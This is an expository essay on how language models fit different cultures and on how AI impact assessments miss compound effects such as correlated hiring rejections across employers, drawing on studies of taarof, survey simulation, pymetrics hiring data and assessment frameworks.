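Persian prompts helped so much with taarof that developers might hope better language skills will also improve cultural fit. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked models to imagine surveying random people about an issue. Across many issues, they compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the share in real surveys.

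Among three of Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, the link was clearly positive only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion when answering in Dutch. Three had the same bias in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The best correlations with public opinion were only around 0.4.

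Part of the problem was that the views of the models' simulated respondents varied far more from one run to the next than real people's views would from one sample to the next. A model's consistency predicted its cultural match better than its language skill did. With only three models in each family, the study can't establish a general relationship, but it does show that a fluent model can still match a culture poorly.

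The taarof result is probably compatible with this. The formulas of taarof are part of how people speak and write Persian, so a model can learn them along with the language. It can learn much less about what Danes think of abortion from Danish vocabulary and grammar.

For values, naming the culture seems to work better than switching language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared the two methods in ten models and found that an explicit cultural perspective improved the match more. Combining them worked no better than naming the culture in English.

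### Fine-tuning and its cost to diversity

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on material from the community, so it can add knowledge that a prompt cannot. The results depend on the material. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on general Persian text, scored 40.7% on the scenarios that call for taarof, slightly below the original model's 41.7%. Fine-tuning on examples of taarof itself worked far better.

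Many researchers have fine-tuned models on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They told each model to answer as a particular person, described by details such as country, age, class and education. They measured alignment by how close the model's answer was to that person's real answer, and diversity by how much the model's answers differed between people from different countries.

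Fine-tuning meant to teach the models about cultures raised every model's alignment, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But it also made the models much less diverse, so that they gave a Nigerian and an Australian much the same answers. Real respondents scored 37.9 for diversity and the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. The fine-tuned models all scored below 11, and one scored 0.5.

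A model can match more individuals' answers by reproducing the population's distribution of answers less accurately. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, 40% answer no, and nothing in their descriptions indicates who will give which answer. A model that always predicts yes matches 60% of them. A model that predicts yes 60% of the time, in line with the population, matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Scoring individual matches therefore favors the model that never predicts the minority's answer.

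That can't be the whole explanation, because the models sometimes settled on an answer that most people had not chosen. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the models always chose "do not trust very much", although 54% of people said they trusted them somewhat. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suspect that fine-tuning confines cultural information to a narrow part of the network, but do not claim to have shown that this causes the collapse. They did not test large models or preference training, so other methods may do less damage.

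Flattening also matters less for norms than for values. People within a country disagree about religion, and a model that gives only the majority view misrepresents the rest. Taarof, by contrast, is a shared rule. The native speakers in Sadr and colleagues' study agreed with one another 88% of the time, so a model that always gives the usual reply will usually be right. But they departed from the expected behaviour in 18% of the scenarios that called for taarof, so a model trained only on the textbook version could follow it more rigidly than Iranians do.

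### Serving several communities at once

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a system could reflect a diverse population. An "Overton" pluralist system presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable system adopts a particular perspective on request, and a distributional system gives each answer as often as the population would.

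The first would offer the worker in Osaka several drafts and explain how they differ. The second would write in the style of her office if she described it. The third would usually apologise but would sometimes write a blunt refusal, in proportion to how many people write one. This makes the third suitable for simulating a survey but not for writing to a boss.

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues built a system for all three purposes in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They trained small models on text from different communities and connected them to a large general model. The large model can summarise the small models' comments, follow the most relevant one or combine their answers into a distribution. The system did better than the large model alone in tests of all three purposes, though the tests mostly concerned values and opinions. Developers can add a missing community without retraining the rest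 of the system. Like grouping raters, the method depends on choosing the right communities.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by some of the same researchers, trains a single model on many tasks that have more than one valid answer, so that it learns to reproduce the spread of answers. This directly addresses the loss of diversity, but it is less obviously useful for etiquette, where the user needs the one reply that suits her situation.

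### Public input and company principles

Developers can also ask the public what principles a model should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, put this question to about 1,000 Americans through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

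Anthropic then trained one model on each document. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other across nine social categories and performed about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. Public input therefore changed the model's behavior, though the participants all came from one country.

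OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible replies to prompts on contested subjects, as part of a collective alignment project it described in August 2025. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It used the disagreements to draft changes and adopted some, mainly as clarifications. It rejected others, including a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular groups.

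Both projects asked people how an AI system should behave, so neither was designed to find out what a particular community's customs are.

The companies' published principles have the same limit. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. When value systems conflict, Claude should be fair and, where feasible, act in ways that a wide variety of people could accept. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant perspectives fairly. If asked about a clear violation of fundamental human rights, however, a model should call it wrong.

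That exception partly addresses the worry about unjust norms, and the rest is reasonable guidance for a user who asks which view of arranged marriage is right. The guidance is less useful for an American emailing an office in Osaka, where the sender and recipient follow conflicting etiquette but human rights aren't at stake.

### Are these gaps closing?

Developers can reply that this is ordinary engineering and each gap will close once somebody works on it. The taarof experiment supports them, because it measured what a model wrote in a described situation, but most of the other improvements were in answers to questionnaires. Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in everyday use. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) cites earlier work in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but seldom adjusted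 their answers to fit.

Testing a model's advice comes closer to testing how it behaves. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* reports that models judged a friend's depression more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when prompted in English than in Chinese. Earlier research had found the same difference among people, so the models adapted in a realistic direction, but that doesn't show which advice would be better for the friend.

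In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three recent models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. He reports that the advice was generally more individualist than local values, except in Japan, where it was more group-oriented. That comparison is doubtful because it treats average survey answers and scores for advice as points on the same scale, and because some of the survey questions look mislabelled. For example, question 45, which he uses to measure attitudes to divorce, is about greater respect for authority.

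His comparisons between prompts don't depend on the survey. When the prompts named the country, switching them from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more so, by about 0.14 points each on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. These small effects are uncertain because the two AI judges who scored the advice agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. If the effects are real, the same change of language can shift two models' advice in opposite directions, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

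Assistants that remember a user's earlier messages may eventually adapt to her better than they could from knowing only her country. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expects this but finds little evidence for it so far.

The engineering reply is therefore convincing for norms that people can describe, illustrate with a few hundred examples and check with members of the community. Taarof meets these conditions because scholars have written about it and millions of people can recognise a mistake. An office in Osaka has no such literature or large community, but its workers may have old emails in which they refused requests. Since 12 examples raised Llama 3's taarof score by 20 points, a few of these emails might teach an assistant more about the office than the word "Japanese" does. The worker would have to realise that the assistant needed the emails and be allowed to share them.

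## Deciding what an impact assessment covers

An email assistant that suited every office could still change how a whole country writes if enough people used it. Whether anyone checks for this effect before release depends on what the assessor chooses to cover. Lawmakers have mostly required assessments for uses such as hiring, policing and welfare, and almost none of these requirements would apply to an email assistant. A hiring system is therefore a better test of how the assessment forms work.

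### What the main instruments cover

Canada has required assessments for longer than most countries. Federal officials who want to automate a decision must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that determines the system's impact level. The 2021 edition of the Secretariat's directive requires officials to complete the assessment before the system goes into production, publish the results, and update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), departments including those for employment, transport and veterans have used the process, and its designers have repeatedly revised the criteria and scoring.

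Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The requirement applies to public bodies and private providers of public services. It also applies to deployers of a few other kinds of system, mainly for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A public hospital that screened job applicants with AI would have to do an assessment, while an ordinary company using the same software generally would not.

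*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an impact assessment must contain. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and whom this may affect. It must also list the specific risks of harm to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. None of these requirements covers systems that other organisations use.

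The duty has not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to hiring.

The Act also has rules on "systemic risk", which sounds closer to a compound effect. They apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this ties the risk to the abilities of single models. In finance, where regulators have used the term for decades, systemic risk means failures that spread from one institution to the next. Hacker and colleagues want the law to cover cases where several models fail together, and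 cases where platforms or public institutions build a model into their work. A modest hiring model used by half of a country's employers could do a lot of damage while staying far below the computing threshold.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, which could include discrimination in hiring, but each developer still assesses its own model.

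Two further instruments are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and societies. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The Council's AI committee adopted the current version in 2024 as non-binding guidance. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute had earlier drafted a much longer version for the Council. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out that version in full, with templates.

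| Instrument | Unit | Assessor | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's questionnaire | One automated decision system | The federal department | Before production, and after changes to functionality or scope |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | One system as one deployer uses it | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before use |
| EU code of practice | One general-purpose model | The model's developer | Before release and afterwards |
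| ISO/IEC 42005 | One system and its foreseeable uses | Any organisation that adopts the standard | At several stages of the system's life |
| Leslie and colleagues' proposal | One AI project | The project team, with people it may affect | Throughout the project |

All five start from a single system, model or project. Several also base the depth of the assessment on how risky that system appears on its own. In Canada, a higher impact level brings stricter requirements. Leslie and colleagues have teams begin with a short preliminary analysis, which determines how much work and consultation should follow. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but compound effects can come from many systems that each look harmless, and those systems get the lightest assessment.

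### A hiring screener goes through the form

A hypothetical public hospital buys software, built on a commercial language model, that ranks applications for clerical jobs. Recruiters read only the top third. Governments do assess staffing tools. For example, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists an assessment of a staffing pilot called Knockri, released in February 2024. The hospital's assessor works through a typical form and makes four reasonable decisions, each of which leaves one kind of compound effect out of the assessment.

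The assessor first limits the scope to this hospital's use of the screener for these jobs. On last year's applications, the screener sometimes misread foreign qualifications. She records the harm as limited because anyone it rejects by mistake can apply to the hospital across town. But if that hospital's screener runs on the same language model, it may well make the same mistake about the same person. Her assessment omits this risk of correlated failure because the other hospital is out of scope.

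Then she chooses the recruiters who do the work today as her baseline, and compares the screener with them on applications from people who did not expect software to read them. After the launch, applicants will learn which phrases score well and have chatbots write applications that use them. The vendor may retrain the screener on the hospital's recent hires, whom the screener helped to choose. Her comparison cannot reveal this feedback because it holds applicants and data fixed.

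Self-driving cars show how much a fixed baseline can matter. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites an estimate that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average through better fuel economy. But people may travel more if travelling takes less effort, and estimates of the increase in household mileage run from 2% to 47%. Over the whole life cycle, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than equivalent cars with drivers, so an assessor who looked only at fuel economy could get the direction of the effect wrong. Extra travel explains only part of this reversal, because the 8% figure also includes manufacturing and new infrastructure.

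The hospital's assessor now lists the possible harms and rates each one separately. Suppose recruiters read 33% of applications from people with unbroken careers but only 30% from people who took a career break. If 200 applicants took a break, about six of their applications go unread because of this difference. The assessor might reasonably call that a small harm. If a thousand employers used screeners with the same slight bias, about 6,000 applications would go unread because of it, even though each assessor had rated her own six correctly. Assessors who rate each harm separately miss this total, even if every employer uses a different model.

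Separate ratings can also hide combined effects inside the hospital. An applicant with both a career break and a foreign diploma may face two small disadvantages, which the form lists in separate rows.

Finally, the director signs the assessment and the hospital switches the screener on. Suppose three of the town's ten large employers screen by software by then. A man whom the software consistently misjudges can still apply to seven where a person will read his application. Over the next few years, those seven switch one at a time. The early switches make little difference to him, but after the last one, none of the ten has a person read his application. That happens long after the director has signed. A duty to update the assessment might not help either. A rule like Canada's requires an update when the system's functionality or scope changes, and neither changes at the hospital when another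 employer buys software.

The form allows the assessor to ring the other hospital, but she has no instruction to do so, no box for the answer, and probably a deadline.

### What evaluators have measured so far

An assessor who wanted to look further would need research to draw on. In the three-layer framework that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, the screener's errors with foreign diplomas belong to the capability layer, any excessive trust recruiters place in its ranking belongs to the human interaction layer, and effects on who finds work in the town belong to the systemic impact layer. The systemic layer also includes "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Weidinger and colleagues accept that a system's direct effects may stay unknown until after release, but suggest that forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give an early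 indication.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used the same layers to sort more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Most tested a model's output in isolation. Few looked at how people used a system or at its effects on society, although such studies were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even the most popular subjects were covered narrowly. Of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias through links between occupations and two genders.

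They attribute this partly to convenience. Anyone with access to a commercial model can send it thousands of test questions, and AI researchers already know how to build automated benchmarks. Using one model to grade another is even cheaper, but if both come from the same base model, the grader may share the blind spots it is supposed to find. Rauh and colleagues argue that evaluators could borrow established social science methods, such as ethnography and studies that follow people over years.

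The review covered only English-language publications and only evaluations already applied to generative AI, which limits how much the gap it found can prove. Older research on hiring algorithms, for example, would not count. A hospital might find some of that older work useful, but it would find much less research on screeners built on language models.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why more benchmarks would not fill the gap. Benchmarks measure immediate output, such as whether an answer is accurate, but changes in behaviour or in what jobs exist come later and depend on what people do with that output. The paper recommends field testing, in which evaluators study regular use. For questions about employment, it recommends programme evaluation, which examines results in the real world. It is a position paper and argues for these methods without showing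 that they would detect a compound effect.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent count. It covers 186 reports that developers published alongside their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

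Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They gave developers a zero for every subject a report left out, but they found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so an outside study of bias would not lose points for ignoring energy use.

The trend among developers is easier to interpret, because it compares developers only with each other. Their average score on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily. The average score was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the next, when the data included only 11 models. In interviews, one employee of a developer said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Another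 said that they downplayed bias in the current political climate.

None of this shows whether research on systemic effects has grown since Rauh and colleagues' review. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society, such as inequality and loss of trust, because those depend on how people deploy a model. That is a fair choice for a study of general-purpose models, whose developers often don't know where people will use their products. But it means that a major recent count of social-impact evaluations leaves out almost all compound effects.

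### Why assessments stay narrow

Andrew Selbst and colleagues described one cause, the "ripple effect trap", in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). It is the failure to understand that putting a technology into a social setting changes the behaviour and values already there. The hospital's assessor makes this mistake if she assumes that recruiters will always treat the ranking as one piece of advice among several. After a year of reading only the top third of applications, they may regard a low rank as evidence against a person, and a recruiter who wants to put forward a low-ranked applicant may have to justify the choice.

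A better-trained assessor might avoid the trap. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, describes a problem that training would not solve. In their account, an "impact" is a stand-in for a harm, and people and institutions have to agree on the stand-in. Their choice may then diverge from what the affected people experience. The vendor of a hiring screener has the data to compare pass rates for men and women, and a reason to do it, because employers worry about discrimination law. There is no agreed measure for the harm of being rejected by every employer for eight months, so assessors may never record it as an impact.

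Money also influences what an assessment covers. One person whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers held just ten interviews, too few to represent the industry, but the remark fits the incentives. A vendor that paid to study the combined effect of all screeners would bear the whole cost, and most of the findings would be about its competitors.

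Critics also complain that completed assessments contain very little. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) examined a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and evaluates employee reviews. The assessment opened with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. Officials had only to give the general type of training data and state whether documented processes existed for dealing with unexpected impacts. Mehta and colleagues found little about why the tool might cause harm, and they suspect that the process may be mainly a rubber stamp.

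They describe a similar problem in China, where companies file short written answers about their algorithms. Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. One assessment from Canada and part of one filing from China show that an organisation can comply with the rules and disclose almost nothing useful, but they can't establish what published assessments are usually like.

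Mehta and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to write since 1970. Officials examined effects piecemeal, and the statements often became justifications for projects. The law also required agencies to respond to every public comment, a strength the AI forms lack. One project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments, far more than most offices could handle. But comments could give assessors information about compound effects that they cannot get any other way. An applicant, for example, could tell the hospital how many other employers had rejected them.

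### A form that includes the question

At least one proposed impact assessment, by Leslie and colleagues, covers compound effects. A project team and the people its system may affect rate each potential harm by how serious it is, how many people it could reach, and how reversible it is. When rating how many people a harm could reach, they consider whether "cumulative or aggregate impacts" could extend it further than they first estimated.

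Under the guidance for this question, teams should consider whether their system could contribute to wider harm when it runs alongside others "that serve similar functions or purposes". For example, a single customer-service chatbot may threaten few jobs, but if companies throughout a sector install similar ones, the right to work becomes a concern. A tool that matches faces to photographs taken from social media could deepen the distrust that earlier companies caused by misusing data. The guidance also covers systems whose moderate energy use becomes significant when added to that of other systems.

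A hospital that followed this guidance would have to consider the screener across town. It would also have to revisit its answers when the system's operating environment changes, which could include the last local employer's decision to automate. In theory, the proposal deals with both the narrow scope and the early sign-off.

The template is less clear than the guidance. Its question is about cumulative impacts "of the system" on people and their descendants. A hurried assessor could read that as the effects of this one screener over many years, and leave out every other employer. A small change of wording would fix this.

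The question is also hard to answer even when its meaning is clear. Leslie and colleagues warn that cumulative impacts build up gradually, are hard to perceive, and often involve several organisations working in the same area. They expect a full answer may require extra research and outside experts. Pérez-Ortiz reports that systematic reviews have found no methods for anticipating indirect, cumulative and long-term effects.

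### Could the hospital answer it?

The hospital has its own applications and rejections, and whatever the vendor has told it. To measure the combined effect of the town's screeners, it would need several facts that other people have.

| What the hospital would need to know | Who might know it |
| --- | --- |
| Which local employers use the same screener | The vendor |
| Which other screeners run on the same language model | The model's developer, in part |
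| Whether the same people get rejected everywhere | Each applicant, for his or her own case |
| How many employers still read every application | Researchers, if they survey employers |
| How long rejected applicants stay out of work | Tax or employment agencies |

The vendor is best placed to help. If it handles the data for all its customers, it could count the people whom several of them rejected, but contracts and data protection law may prevent it from combining those records, and it has little to gain from publishing the result. Under Article 27, deployers are already expected to take account of information from the provider when they describe risks, so lawmakers could add such counts to what vendors must supply. The AI Act also requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. Once that duty applies, the hospital might be able to find other public hospitals with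 the same screener, but the register would not show what private employers use.

The assessor could get a rougher answer by asking the vendor how many customers it has in the region, calling the other large employers, and asking rejected applicants where else they had applied. She might then write that the same people are probably being turned down in several places, and that she can't tell how many. The chatbot example in the guidance requires no more precision than that.

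Even a vague answer could justify some small precautions, because they don't require an estimate of the total harm. Recruiters could read a random tenth of the applications that the screener ranks low. This would give a chance to some of the people it consistently misjudges and show what kinds of mistakes it makes. The hospital could choose a different product from its neighbour's, but this would help only if the two products failed on different people.

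This is a good reply to the claim that deployers can do nothing about compound effects, but a weaker one to the claim that assessments miss them. The hospital would not know whether its precautions were worth the recruiters' time, or whether the problem was growing each year. If every other employer carried on as before, most of the harm would remain. To measure the harm, somebody would have to compare several employers' decisions about the same applicants, and the hospital sees only its own.

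## Checking what happens when many systems are used at once

Suppose a researcher could compare ten employers' decisions about the same 100,000 qualified applicants. Each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 30% of them. The number of people all ten reject depends on how much the employers' mistakes overlap.

| Screening software | Error rate at each employer | Qualified people whom all ten reject |
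| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten unrelated models | 30% | 0.6 |
| One model at five employers, unrelated models at the other five | 30% | 73 |
| One model at all ten | 30% | 30,000 |

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject an applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so on average fewer than one person is rejected everywhere. If five of the employers share a model, they in effect make one decision. An applicant then has six separate chances instead of ten, and about 73 people are rejected everywhere (0.3⁶ of 100,000). If all ten share the model, an applicant has only one chance, and 30,000 people are rejected everywhere. An assessor at any one employer would measure a 30% error rate in all three cases.

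Partial overlap can also do a lot of harm. Suppose the ten employers buy ten different products, but every product wrongly rejects the same 5% of applicants, perhaps those with foreign diplomas, and their other mistakes are independent. Each employer still rejects 30% of applicants, but about 5,000 people are now rejected by all ten.

### Measuring correlated failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this overlap, which they call outcome homogenization:

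homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if the failures were independent, so a value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The three cases in the table score 1, 123 and about 51,000. Dividing by the expected rate allows accurate systems to be compared with inaccurate ones, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many people are affected. In the example, a score of 123 corresponds to only 73 people out of 100,000. An assessor should report the number of people affected along with the ratio.

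The same researchers tested whether systems built from shared components fail the same people. Using German credit records, they trained two models for different prediction tasks, either on the same people's data or on different people's data. The models that shared data failed the same people more often, even though average error rates were almost identical in the two set-ups. This pattern usually held on other datasets. The overlap in failures was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of it.

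Sharing a large pretrained model, which is closer to the hospital's situation, gave mixed results. In one test, models had to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch failed together more than models built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the one small dataset, while CLIP's broader training protected against this. Among the models built on CLIP, those that left its internal settings unchanged failed together more than those that developers had fully retrained. Two hospitals' screeners might therefore run on the same language model and still make fairly different mistakes, depending on how each vendor adapted it.

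### Real applicants and a shared vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real hiring decisions with data from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants through online games. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They counted "do not recommend" as a rejection, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at those that were not recommended.

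Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3% of these people would have been rejected from all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with roughly 0.02% if the decisions had been independent. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates differed between positions, but the researchers still found more universal rejection than chance would produce after accounting for those differences.

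Some companies used the same model, but few people applied to two companies that shared one. Most of the overlap came from different models that scored applicants on the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days.

The data show that rejections overlap, but they don't measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't show whether mistakes overlap too. Some of those 21 people may have been unsuited to all ten positions.

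The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there overlapped no more than chance would predict, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra overlap may be distinctive of a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, and recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the weakest ones, so some excess overlap would appear even without shared software.

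A simulation gives a better idea of how serious the problem was for applicants. Because the models always give the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could run people's old game results through models for jobs they had never applied for. All 939 people in the sample passed at least 52 of the 495 models. The researchers then limited each person to a more realistic set of jobs, using the models that had assessed other applicants to the same positions. People needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. In this market, the main effect of the overlap was that people had to apply more widely, although passing the screen only meant that a recruiter would consider them.

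The same records also show how pooling results from many systems can hide a problem. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is within that limit. But when researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% showed this kind of disparity against Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Anyone who studies many systems together therefore needs the separate results as well as the total.

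### Shared mistakes in language models and medicine

The pymetrics models were not language models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which firms use language models to rank résumés and then interview their top-ranked applicants. If each of n firms ranked applicants at random and interviewed a quarter of them, 0.75ⁿ of applicants would get no interview, or about 6% with ten firms. In the simulation, the share without an interview was somewhat higher when all the firms used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when they chose models at random.

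If the best models have become more alike, buying one from a different company will do less than an employer might expect to help it avoid its neighbours' mistakes. The simulation did not account for whether the résumés suited the jobs, so, like the pymetrics data, it measures overlapping rejections but cannot show which were unfair.

Medicine offers cases with a clearer right answer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found overlapping failures among commercial systems in several fields, and improving individual models mostly left the overlap in place. In dermatology, it found racial disparities in the pattern of failures across models but not across human experts. Some of the images were also hard for dermatologists, but that explained only part of the overlap.

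### Do shared models leave applicants worse off?

The example of 30,000 people assumes that employers take everyone their software approves, but real employers have a limited number of jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. If ten firms share a ranking and each has one vacancy, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and the tenth hires the person ranked tenth, even though the other nine firms preferred someone else. Ten people find jobs whether or not the firms share a ranking. Economists call this a matching market, and *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) takes the same approach to shared algorithms.

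This is a strong reply to the claim that shared software must put more people out of work, but it doesn't settle who is out of work or for how long. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete each year for 50 one-year contracts, so the unemployment rate is always 50%. If employers choose at random each year, about three people will go five years without a contract (100 × 0.5⁵). If every employer uses the same ranking and it never changes, the same 50 people will never get one.

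The paper raises two further worries. Firms with the same ranking may all pursue the same few candidates, so many searches fail, which wastes time even if everyone eventually finds a job. A shared ranking could also be more likely to shut out members of a particular race or gender, which can be unjust even if the number of jobs stays the same.

Employers can lose out as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that competing firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same more accurate algorithm, even if no unexpected event makes the algorithm fail.

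Two hospitals each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is much better than the others, and a coin toss decides which hospital chooses first. A recruiter picks the best applicant 60% of the time from three people and 70% of the time from two, and different recruiters make mistakes independently. A computer program is more accurate, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table shows a hospital's chance of hiring her.

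| | The other hospital uses a recruiter | The other hospital uses the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This hospital uses a recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| This hospital uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each hospital is more likely to hire the best applicant if it uses the program, whatever the other hospital does. But if both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 44% if both use recruiters, so the hospitals are in a prisoner's dilemma. A second recruiter takes a fresh look at anyone the first overlooked, whereas a second hospital using the program relies on the same ranking as the first. If the first hospital overlooks the best applicant, the second hires her only half the time with the shared program, compared with 70% of the time with a second recruiter. The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate program would remove it. If the program ranked the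 best applicant first 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between second and last, one of the hospitals would hire her 90% of the time, slightly more than the 88% with recruiters.

### When an office runs out of capacity

Compound effects can also arise when many systems draw on something scarce, such as officials' time. Suppose an office can handle 1,000 filings a week and receives 700. Twenty AI assistants come onto the market, and each leads its users to submit 20 extra filings a week, only 2% of the office's capacity. The office now receives 1,100 filings a week, so its backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year.

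An assessor who checked any one assistant against the original workload would predict 720 filings a week, well within capacity. The first fifteen assistants would use up the spare capacity, and the backlog would start with the sixteenth. The last five would not be solely to blame, though, because withdrawing any five of the twenty would stop the backlog from growing.

Growing delays might give the office some warning. In the simplest model of a queue, where filings arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to process, the average time to complete one is proportional to 1/(capacity − arrivals). With fourteen assistants in use, the office would receive 980 filings a week and could still keep up, but the average filing would take 15 times as long to complete as it did at 700 a week.

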